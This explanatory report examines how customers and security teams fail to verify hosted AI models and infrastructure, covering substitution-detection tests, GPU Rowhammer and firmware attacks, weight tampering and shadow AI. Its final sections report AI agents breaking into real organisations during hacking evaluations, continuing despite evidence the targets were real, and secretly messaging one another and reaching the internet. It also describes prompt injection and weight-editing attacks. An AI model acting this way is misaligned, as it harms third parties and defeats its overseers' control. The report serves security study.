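Trained classifiers were about 50% accurate at telling quantised models from the originals, no better than chance. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The MMD test had some success with large models when every answer came from the 8-bit version, but when only 20% did, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results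 against 8-bit versions, so the test's success seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

The researchers also turned off the randomness in two small models and directly compared the answers from various live services with those from their own copies. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and serving software probably account for this, so a mismatch doesn't show that a provider has done anything wrong.

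Zhu and colleagues published their rank test in June 2025, after trying it on versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 3 to 9 billion weights. They averaged each test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. Against 4-bit versions, the rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64, outperforming MMD on all three models. It mostly missed 8-bit versions, averaging 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral and 0.13 for Llama. It detected hidden instructions much more reliably, averaging at least 0.86 when the simulated provider secretly added a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

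The researchers also tested live services, treating a power above 0.5 as a significant difference. Llama 3.2 3B differed significantly from the reference at both Nebius (0.96) and Novita (0.99), while Gemma at Nebius did not (0.31). For Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the rank test showed no significant difference, but MMD indicated one with a power of 1.00. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted MMD's position-by-position comparison. When the researchers restored the space, the power dropped to 0.21. A customer who relied on MMD alone might have wrongly accused Hugging Face of swapping the model.

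The strongest evidence of actual substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven failed a check that matches a model's answers to known fingerprints. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. These findings don't extend to official providers, which would lose far more if caught.

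### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that wants to avoid detection can substitute on only a fraction of requests. Call this fraction e, and let Q now stand for the substitute's answers. The customer receives the mixture

M = (1 − e)P + eQ.

MMD represents each answer as a list of numbers (its features) and measures the distance between the average lists of the two sets. The average for the mixture is (1 − e) times P's average plus e times Q's average. Subtracting P's average leaves e times the difference between Q's and P's averages, so the mixture's distance from P is e times Q's distance from P. For the squared distance, which Gao and colleagues call MMD, the factor is e².

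Random error in the estimated distance falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. If the distance shrinks to a fraction e of its original size, the customer needs about 1/e² times as many samples to keep the error equally small relative to it. At e = 0.1, that is 100 times as many, so the 250 answers in Gao and colleagues' simulations would become 25,000. Their most expensive single audit cost $0.93, so the larger audit would still be affordable, but a provider would notice 25,000 repetitive requests much more easily. The same arithmetic helps explain why MMD did so badly in the April 2025 experiment. At 20% substitution, it would have needed about 25 times as many samples to do as well as under full substitution.

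Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, showed that the number of samples can grow more slowly than this, as roughly 1/e, if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the real model almost never would. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are giveaways of this kind. With 10% substitution, 5% of all answers are giveaways, and the chance of seeing none in 59 answers is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Under full substitution, five answers would be enough, so the customer needs about 12 times as many samples to detect 10% substitution, rather than 100 times. False alarms stay below 5% only if the real model produces a giveaway no more than about once in 1,200 answers.

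The test looks for such giveaways by asking for random digits or strings, because language models are bad at producing random output and each is biased in its own way. In an experiment with 17 commercial models, it took a median of about 64 requests to detect 5% substitution, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. This is close to the 1/e pattern, where e is the fraction substituted. The medians exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were harder to tell apart. The version meant for real audits controls false alarms more tightly and returns to the 1/e² rate. With 80 requests, it caught 30% substitution 85% of the time.

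Detection is harder still because honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default instructions, all of which change the answers. Mei and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm recalibrated versions of MMD and the rank test so that they would not flag these ordinary differences. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, both recalibrated tests had zero power.

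The team's own test first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of answers looks most typical of the named model. This step absorbs much of the ordinary variation, which tends to affect all the answers together. The test then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the total with what honest set-ups produce. The same 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It was zero in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. A provider might make the same substitution by quietly keeping customers on the older release.

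### Why the tests need a trusted copy

All of these methods compare the service with a reference. Nobody can write down the distribution P for a language model, so the tester has to sample it from a source known to be genuine. The verdict depends on that reference being right. A tester who accidentally used a quantised copy might clear a provider that quantises and accuse one that doesn't.

A customer can run its own copy of an open-weight model, although the largest ones need expensive hardware. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires such a copy and so works only for open-weight models. A customer of a closed model has to use someone else's API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares a reseller's API with the developer's official one, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. Across 16 endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have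 been profitable for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 control runs.

This works for checking resellers, but not the developer. If a developer quietly served a compressed version of its own closed model, the customer would have no reference to compare it with except the official API, which is the one being tested. The customer could save old answers and test whether new ones differ, which Gao and colleagues suggest for tracking changes over time. That would reveal a change, but not whether the original answers came from the advertised model.

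*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way for a developer to prove its honesty by cooperating with an auditor. Many models now reason at length before answering, and services such as OpenAI's and Google's show users a short summary of that reasoning. The auditor picks a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The provider turns on the add-on when generating summaries. The auditor can later count the secret words in a summary without access to the provider's machines.

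In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the task type, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Shuffling sentences or deleting words barely affected detection, but a bilingual rewrite, which replaced many of the words, cut it to 79% on average. The researchers also trained substitute models to imitate the marked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the forgeries passed.

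The method also checks only the summary, so it would not detect a provider that used the genuine model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer. Detecting that requires evidence from the machine that produced the answer, such as hardware attestation.

### A breach that leaves the answers unchanged

Even with a perfect substitution test, a customer could not detect many security failures. In November 2025, attackers stole data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to the website where developers manage their API accounts. Apostol reports in *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* that the attack began with fraudulent text messages.

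According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI published its account the next day. The stolen data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It did not include conversations, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details.

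The models gave the same answers as before throughout those 17 days. P and Q were equal, so the tests described above would have detected nothing. The customer's own logs would not have helped either, because the attackers took the data from Mixpanel's systems and never touched the customer's application. The relevant alerts belonged to Mixpanel, OpenAI's supplier, and customers learned of the breach when OpenAI chose to tell them.

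Criminals could still use the stolen names, email addresses and OpenAI account numbers to write convincing fake messages from OpenAI, and the company warned customers to expect this. A customer who had heard about the breach on 9 November could have warned its staff two weeks earlier. OpenAI's first account also omitted that the breach had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. The company added this on 19 December, although it said it had notified those users at the same time as everyone else. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

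OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports that a supplier attack in 2026 affected something more sensitive, the keys the company uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its certificates, but Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June. Testing the models' answers would not have revealed this attack either.

### Why providers withhold detail

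Providers have good reasons to withhold some information from customers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that giving outsiders access to a running service can conflict with privacy, safety and the protection of proprietary information.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw server logs. Providers process requests from many customers at once, often on the same chip, so the logs could expose other people's conversations. But privacy doesn't explain why a provider can't tell the hotel chain which model version and numerical precision it used for the chain's own request.

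Providers have the strongest trade-secret case for withholding detailed numerical outputs. Cai and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed a model's full output probabilities using logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Several major providers then removed or restricted the setting. Related work extracted part of a production model through its API. An exact version number helps a competitor much less. The numerical precision a model runs at reveals a little about the provider's costs, but Together.ai was already disclosing its use of quantisation in 2024.

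Preventing abuse also justifies some secrecy. People who know exactly what a filter detects can word their requests to avoid it, and publishing security alerts during an attack could help the attacker. The second reason weakens once the provider has contained the attack, and neither is much reason to withhold how long the provider keeps data or which suppliers receive it.

A provider could reasonably keep its server logs, full probabilities and filter rules private while telling each customer the exact model version, the precision, the retention period and the names of its suppliers. A dishonest provider could still lie, but the customer would have a specific claim to test and, if it proved false, to enforce under the contract. A provider that saves money by substituting models has a reason to keep these details vague, and customers cannot tell from the outside whether a provider is withholding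 them to hide substitution or out of caution.

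## Firmware, accelerators and networks beneath the operating system

Suppose the hotel chain stops using a hosted model and rents a server to run an open-weight model itself. It can now check the hash of the model file, choose the numerical precision and log every answer. But an attacker who controls the right part of the server could still change those answers, or copy the model, without the chain's security software detecting it.

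That software is usually endpoint detection, which monitors a computer's processes and files from within the operating system. If an unfamiliar program starts reading password files, endpoint detection can raise an alarm or stop it. It has little data about problems in parts of the machine that the operating system doesn't control. Cyber Security News (2026) makes this point about firmware, the low-level software stored in a machine's components, in an article that also promotes a firmware-monitoring company.

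### The layers of an AI server

The operating system, usually Linux, shares the main processor and memory among programs. Its core, the kernel, can control everything those programs do. The kernel uses software called drivers to control devices, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of an AI model's calculations. A GPU has its own memory, which holds the model's weights while the model runs.

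The server contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and firmware, and it works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to remotely restart a crashed machine or install new firmware.

Large models often need many servers connected by a very fast network. In an ordinary transfer, the operating system at each end handles the data. With remote direct memory access, the operating system sets up the connection, and the network cards then copy data directly between the machines' memory. InfiniBand networks are commonly used for this.

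| Layer | What endpoint detection sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Programs, files, logins and ordinary network connections | Anything that a compromised kernel hides |
| Drivers | Their versions, and the loading of a new one | Misuse of a driver that is already running |
| GPU and its memory | The program that sends work to the GPU | What the work does there, and any change to the weights |
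| Management controller | Some effects on the server, such as a restart | The controller's firmware, logins and network traffic |
| Fast network | The program that opened the connection | The data that the cards then move |

### One flipped bit

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. If a program reads one row of cells often enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it in the memory of a separate graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model that some cloud providers also rent out.

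One attack program, which needed no special privileges, could alter another user's data when the two users took turns on the same GPU. Osborne notes in *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) that a single flipped bit was enough to cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A common format gives each weight 16 bits, five of which set its scale. If the first of those five flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times larger. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, and later layers receive values far outside the range that occurred in training.

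Endpoint detection would show only an ordinary program using the GPU. The model file on disk would still have the right hash, because the change exists only in the GPU's memory. The hotel chain would soon notice that its model had stopped working, but it might spend a long time looking for the cause in its own software.

NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can find and repair a flipped bit. It uses about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off.

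### GPUBreach

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the Toronto group's next attack, used flipped bits to corrupt page tables, the records that determine which parts of the GPU's memory each program may use. On an A6000 with error correction off, this gave an unprivileged program access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers read another program's secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model.

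They also cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by altering a single instruction in an NVIDIA math library that many models use. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a defender who compared the weights in GPU memory with the original file would find no difference.

The attack then spread from the GPU to the rest of the server. NVIDIA's driver used some data from the GPU without checking it, and the researchers exploited this to gain root, meaning full control of the operating system. They succeeded even when the IOMMU, a hardware barrier that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on. An attacker with root can switch off endpoint detection or feed it false information.

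GPUBreach doesn't work with error correction on, and it needs a memory-sharing feature that some virtual-GPU services disable. The researchers used real bit flips only on the A6000. They simulated the flips on two other GPU models to test the attack's last step, from GPU to operating system. They didn't establish whether the attack works under confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a customer's data even from the machine's operator.

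Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. They reported the Rowhammer attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its existing notice about Rowhammer. They later told Google, which paid them a $600 bounty.

### GPUThor

Error correction on these cards protects data in groups of 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but it can fail to detect three. GPUHammer produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, so two or three hardly ever landed in the same group. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on NVIDIA's A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 cards with error correction off.

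The researchers then turned on error correction in the A6000 and attacked four sections of its memory. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without reporting a problem. Each detected error stops the GPU until someone resets it. The researchers estimated that an attacker causing about one an hour could keep a cloud server out of action for five and a half hours a day.

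The same errors let an attacker take over the whole server. After a detected error, the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds, which was long enough to gain root if the IOMMU was off. The undetected error also worked with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable memory locations took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction on. The paper shows this only for the A6000, because the researchers had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on. Other customers of that provider would also have been unable to follow NVIDIA's advice to use it.

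GPUThor flipped no bits on the newer GDDR6 cards the researchers tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM memory. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs for AI use HBM, so the attack is a much better-established threat to workstations and cheaper rented cards than to the clusters that train the largest models. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective".

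The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August and, according to The Next Web, issued a security notice on 21 August. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November.

The card counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in that count could warn an administrator of an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. The card also records which memory rows it has replaced after detecting errors, but this record omits any error that got past the correction.

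### Management controllers

A management controller can do almost anything to a server that a technician standing in front of it could. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security researchers found in a widely used controller firmware made by American Megatrends (AMI). The researchers also wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in.

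From the controller, the team opened a command line on the server's operating system without any user's password. They also switched off Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to run at startup. Endpoint detection might record the restart and the commands, but the commands would seem to come from someone at the server's keyboard. Endpoint detection would not record how the intruder got into the controller.

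AMI has since patched the flaws. The firmware had lacked several standard protections that ordinary computers have against memory attacks, which made the exploits easier to write. NVIDIA warns that controllers often sit outside a company's security monitoring and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect. It advises companies to put the controllers on a separate network and collect their logs. Server owners can do both, so much of their limited visibility comes from not monitoring the controllers.

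### Changing a model after the checks

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells firmware monitoring, published a demonstration with NVIDIA that combined several of these layers. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's own account, reports that the demonstration showed compromised infrastructure could alter a model and its reasoning outside the view of traditional security controls.

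The demonstration relies on a company checking the model file before loading it into memory and using it to answer questions. After that check, a component with enough privileges can change the weights or the standing instructions, and nothing prompts the company to check again. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling this an "integrity gap" between the file and the running model.

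*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the tampering can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Subtler changes might do more harm, because fewer people would notice them. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) relays the example of a coding assistant that starts to favour unsafe libraries or weaken the checks that confirm a website is genuine.

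Both partners have a commercial interest here, and Eclypsium had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months earlier (Eclypsium, 2025). The basic claim is still easy to believe, since anyone with full control of a computer can change its memory contents, but it is little evidence of how often attackers will gain that control. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and drivers, which defenders already have many ways to protect.

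A test by another vendor needed no firmware at all. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring. The technique, rank-one model editing, replaces a table of weights W in one layer with

W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by v·x, which measures how closely x lines up with v. If v matches the model's internal representation of one subject, answers about that subject change, while inputs for which v·x is near zero give almost the same output as before. A hotel chain that tested its chatbot on refunds and check-in times would probably not notice that the chatbot now gave the wrong emergency number.

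Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools built for the main processor miss this kind of change, though such tools might still catch the malicious module when it arrives. Stealthium's sensor links each task on the GPU to the Python code that launched it, and the company is still researching how to detect the altered weights themselves. A defender could also periodically recompute the hash of the weights in GPU memory. This would catch the attack if the checking software had not been compromised, but it would not catch the tampering with library code in GPUBreach.

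### What a tenant inherits

Other customers have probably used the hotel chain's rented server before. Providers normally wipe the disks and install a fresh operating system between customers, but this doesn't replace the firmware. In 2019, Eclypsium described an attack it named Cloudborne, in which one customer plants malicious code in the server's management controller and the code remains when the next customer rents the server.

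Some network cards raise the same problem. NVIDIA's BlueField, a data processing unit, is a network card with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Cloud providers use it to run the firewall and isolate customers from one another. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, explain that reinstalling the server's operating system leaves the card's software untouched. By default, the card also trusts the server's administrator. On a rented server, the administrator is often the customer, whom the card is supposed to contain. Nanos et al. checked only a handful of providers for this fault and found at least one server on which a customer could reach the card's internal computer.

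A tenant can look up the driver version and usually see whether error correction is on. It can't normally read the management controller's firmware or find out who used the machine before. A well-run provider blocks tenants from the controller, because a tenant who could inspect it could probably attack it too. This isolation therefore makes tenants more dependent on what the provider tells them, unless the hardware can supply signed evidence of which firmware it is running (attestation).

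### Old software at GPU clouds

Nanos and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates "neoclouds", the newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, the firm tested 32 clusters at 25 providers. The sample isn't random, because the providers supplied the clusters for the ratings, and they might be expected to fix problems before the tests.

The testers looked only for publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes, some of them documented for more than three years. At several providers, they used a flaw that NVIDIA had already fixed to break out of a container (a lightweight way of separating programs on one machine), though a virtual machine around the container still confined them. Microsoft's Azure, one of the better-rated providers, had an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum version.

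In the worst case, the software on a shared cluster was more than two years out of date, and the testers could run code in the area of a second customer account, which they had set up themselves. One of the real customers on that cluster sold access to open-weight models through OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues warn that an intruder might have read users' prompts and changed the replies.

The testers also found problems in the high-speed InfiniBand networks, which use numerical keys to separate customers. One provider had left a default key active, which let the testers list 532 machines and other devices on the network, including those of other customers. At another provider, the testers' four servers couldn't reach each other but could find 80 machines on the network. Endpoint detection on the other customers' servers would have had little chance of detecting these queries, because they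 went through the network's own management system.

One provider's monitoring dashboard hid other customers' data, but the credential behind it gave access to every customer's logs, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. SemiAnalysis reported all its findings to the providers, and either received written confirmation of the fixes or verified them itself. Before that, the affected customers had no practical way to discover the problem themselves.

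### Do real attackers bother with hardware?

Many security engineers would say that attention to firmware and memory chips is misplaced, because real intruders use unpatched software and stolen passwords. The known cases mostly support this view. The LiteLLM attackers stole passwords and keys, and the Mixpanel breach began with fraudulent text messages. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they exploited flaws in a data-processing service and used the credentials they found there, according to Nanos and colleagues.

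There seems to be no public report of a Rowhammer attack on GPU memory outside a laboratory. But in June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a critical flaw in AMI's management controller firmware to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing didn't identify any victims or show that anyone used the flaw to tamper with an AI model.

The lack of reported GPU attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. Few companies monitor GPU errors closely, and an attack that changed a handful of answers might leave no other trace. But there would also be no reports if nobody had ever tried. A better reason to doubt that these attacks have happened is that attackers have easier options. Someone who can break into a cluster through two-year-old software does not need to spend four days looking for weak spots in a memory chip.

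For most companies, it makes sense to patch software and protect passwords before worrying about Rowhammer. Firmware deserves more attention than GPU memory faults because an ordinary break-in can lead to a firmware compromise. An intruder who gets root through an old flaw may be able to plant malicious code in the management controller or network card that survives when the company reinstalls the server and considers the incident closed.

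### Watching from the network card

A data processing unit can also help defenders. It has its own processor, so it can monitor a server without relying on the server's operating system, and an intruder who has taken over that operating system can't simply switch the monitoring off. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes a plan by NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike to collect security telemetry this way from AI agents' workloads, using NVIDIA's BlueField-4. The product was not yet in use when the companies announced it, and they expected the first systems to reach customers in the second half of 2026.

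This kind of monitor is well suited to catching theft. If someone copied a large model's weights to an unfamiliar address, the card could record the transfer and perhaps block it, even if the thief controlled the server. Encryption would hide the transfer's content but not its size or destination.

A monitor on the network card is much less useful against tampering. A flipped bit in GPU memory never crosses the network, and neither does an edit to the weights by a program already on the server. The management controller often has its own network connection, which bypasses the card. In NVIDIA's standard design, the BlueField card handles traffic to storage and the outside world, while GPUs in different servers exchange data over a separate network, so a monitor on the card would miss most of the traffic between machines during training.

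The defender must also be able to trust the card. If a tenant can reach the card's internal computer, as on the server that SemiAnalysis found, an intruder can alter the monitor along with everything else.

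## AI systems and agents that their own operators do not monitor

Security teams also miss AI systems that their own organisations run. The hotel chain could log every AI tool on its staff's laptops, every model its engineers start on a company server and every action its agents take. But often nobody has switched the logging on, or the logs go to a team that reads them for another purpose.

### Unapproved AI use by staff

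Security specialists call the use of AI tools without an employer's approval "shadow AI". To study it in essential services, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people from 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. They held one interview of 45 to 60 minutes with each organisation. Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams. The researchers analysed the first six interviews together to agree on themes, then divided the rest among themselves.

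Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations reported shadow AI, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people used shadow AI. Most of the use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and getting help with code. It continued after employers provided an approved assistant, and some of the users were administrators with special access to company systems.

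Staff had pasted or uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft regulatory submissions into public chatbots. At one organisation, software that detects sensitive material leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. No participant described a major incident or a malicious employee, and several thought the risk was small because little customer data was involved. The researchers disagreed because internal engineering information about a power or water network can matter to national security.

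Most of the organisations preferred monitoring to blocking. A ban may just move the activity to personal phones, where the employer can't see it, and a determined employee can still photograph the screen.

Approved software also causes problems, because vendors add AI features after the organisation has assessed the product. One participant described an AI assistant that could reveal a colleague's pay by combining data the user was allowed to open, so an access log would show no violation.

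The study's main weakness is that senior people can report only what they have heard about. This matters most for its finding that nobody had seen unapproved agents. Some staff had built their own systems for searching company documents with a language model, and one participant said managers learned of these only when the builders wanted to share them. An employee who kept an agent private would have gone unnoticed.

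### Unregistered model servers

Those homemade search systems need a model server, a program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs. An engineer can download one for free and run it on a workstation. If the model runs there too, software that looks for visits to ChatGPT's website will not detect its use, because the requests never leave the company's network.

Suppose an engineer at the hotel chain builds such a system from documents in her account, including some about planned redundancies. If she shares its address with her department, colleagues can ask it about documents they have no permission to open. The document store's log shows only that the engineer read her own files.

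Agents often reach their tools through another kind of server, which follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, by the security company Red Canary, warns that many organisations can't see how their AI tools are configured, what data they can reach or what they can do. It advises keeping an internal list of approved MCP servers and checking the code of each one before use. The list only helps with servers that people submit for approval, so defenders have to search the network to find the others.

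### What the breach surveys measure

The Ponemon Institute's annual survey of data breaches now covers shadow AI. IBM, which sells security software, sponsors the survey and analyses the results. The newest edition includes 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than twice the previous year's share, and that over two-thirds of the organisations had no governance process to limit it.

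Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the 43% can't be applied to companies in general. Shadow AI can also be involved in an incident without having caused it. Some of the increase may have occurred because investigators have learned to look for it.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that about one in five organisations surveyed had an attack on their AI models or applications, and that 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reported using such controls. If the two questions measured the same thing, only about half of the organisations without an AI-related attack lacked controls. The difference is large, but a company that has just had a breach may judge its own controls more harshly.

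In a survey for Cato Networks, a security vendor, 61% of 600 IT leaders had found unauthorised AI tools, but only 26% had software for monitoring AI use, according to BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI*. At least 35% must therefore have found the tools without such software, perhaps by chance. Some of those who found nothing may not have looked.

### One instruction, many actions

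Agents make monitoring harder because they act on other systems. Suppose a hotel manager tells an agent to deal with last weekend's complaints about a broken lift. The agent reads 60 emails, opens 45 bookings, refunds 30 guests and writes to all of them. It does this through the manager's account, so the booking system records the 30 refunds as the manager's.

One of those refunds is €4,000 to somebody who never stayed at the hotel. The manager may have asked for it, the agent may have misread a booking, or one of the emails may have contained hidden instructions to pay it, an attack known as prompt injection. The booking system's log entry is the same in all three cases because it records that the account issued the refund, but not the reason.

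Giving agents their own accounts separates their actions from the manager's. This helps less when many agents share one account, because operators then can't tell from the log which agent did what. Fewer than half of the organisations in IBM's survey were actively securing the accounts that programs and agents use.

An investigator would need five records to explain the refund:

| Record | What it would show about the €4,000 refund |
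|---|---|
| Instruction | What the manager asked for, the company's standing instructions, and any other text the agent read |
| Model version | Which model chose the action, so that an investigator can run the same one again |
| Tool calls | Every email opened and every command sent to the booking system, in order |
| Permissions | Whose account the agent used, what that account allowed at the time, and who approved the payment |
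| Results | What each tool returned, and whether the money left the bank |

These records usually start out in different places. The agent's software has the instruction, the booking system has the refund, and a separate identity service has the permissions. To join them, the company has to attach the same run number to every entry. Timestamps alone aren't enough if twenty agents are working at once.

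Red Canary recommends sending all requests to models through a proxy, a program that passes them on and keeps a central log. Without the proxy, some coding agents leave their instructions only in a file on the user's computer. The proxy records the agent's requests and the model's replies, but not everything the tools then do, so the tool servers need their own logs. Red Canary also advises looking for suspicious sequences of actions. Reading a private file or writing to a public page is normal for many agents, but an agent that writes to a public page right after reading a private file may be leaking the file.

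### Training platforms outside the security team's view

AI developers run agents on a much larger scale than hotels do. A model in training or testing usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that the developer creates for one task and then discards. Researchers want to know whether the model completed the task, while a security team would look for new administrator accounts and unexpected network connections. The platform may record only what the researchers need, or it may record everything and send none of it to the security team.

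Two leading developers had gaps in monitoring their own AI systems in 2026. OpenAI used automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company began setting up a common baseline of monitoring for accounts and networks across its research platforms only after the break-in.

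*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies therefore monitored their engineers' coding agents more closely than agents that they ran without the usual safeguards and told to break into computers.

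### The connection Anthropic did not know about

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, built some of these exercises. A misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, but neither company knew, and Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no connection. Claude models then broke into the systems of real organisations.

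OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It wrote to the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

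In August, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed while it was gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the wider search found no other cases as serious.

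The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alarm on any outside connection would have given staff plenty of time to step in. The evidence of the January incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months because nobody had a reason to look for a connection that wasn't supposed to exist.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, it wrote that they had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the simulation, which the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. For the September report, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its saved transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic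 concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

The researchers needed both the transcript and the exact model version to run the experiment, which is a practical reason to keep both. Anthropic also used the saved transcripts to test new monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that no real systems were involved. To check an agent's explanation, a defender needs to compare it with the tool calls and results.

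### The messages between OpenAI's agents

OpenAI believed that the agents in its hacking tests were working separately in sealed sandboxes. They had in fact found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. The company's staff noticed parts of this several times before they understood it, as the chronology from OpenAI shows:

| Date in 2026 | What was happening | What OpenAI noticed |
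|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a file | No alert reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | At about this time, one internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
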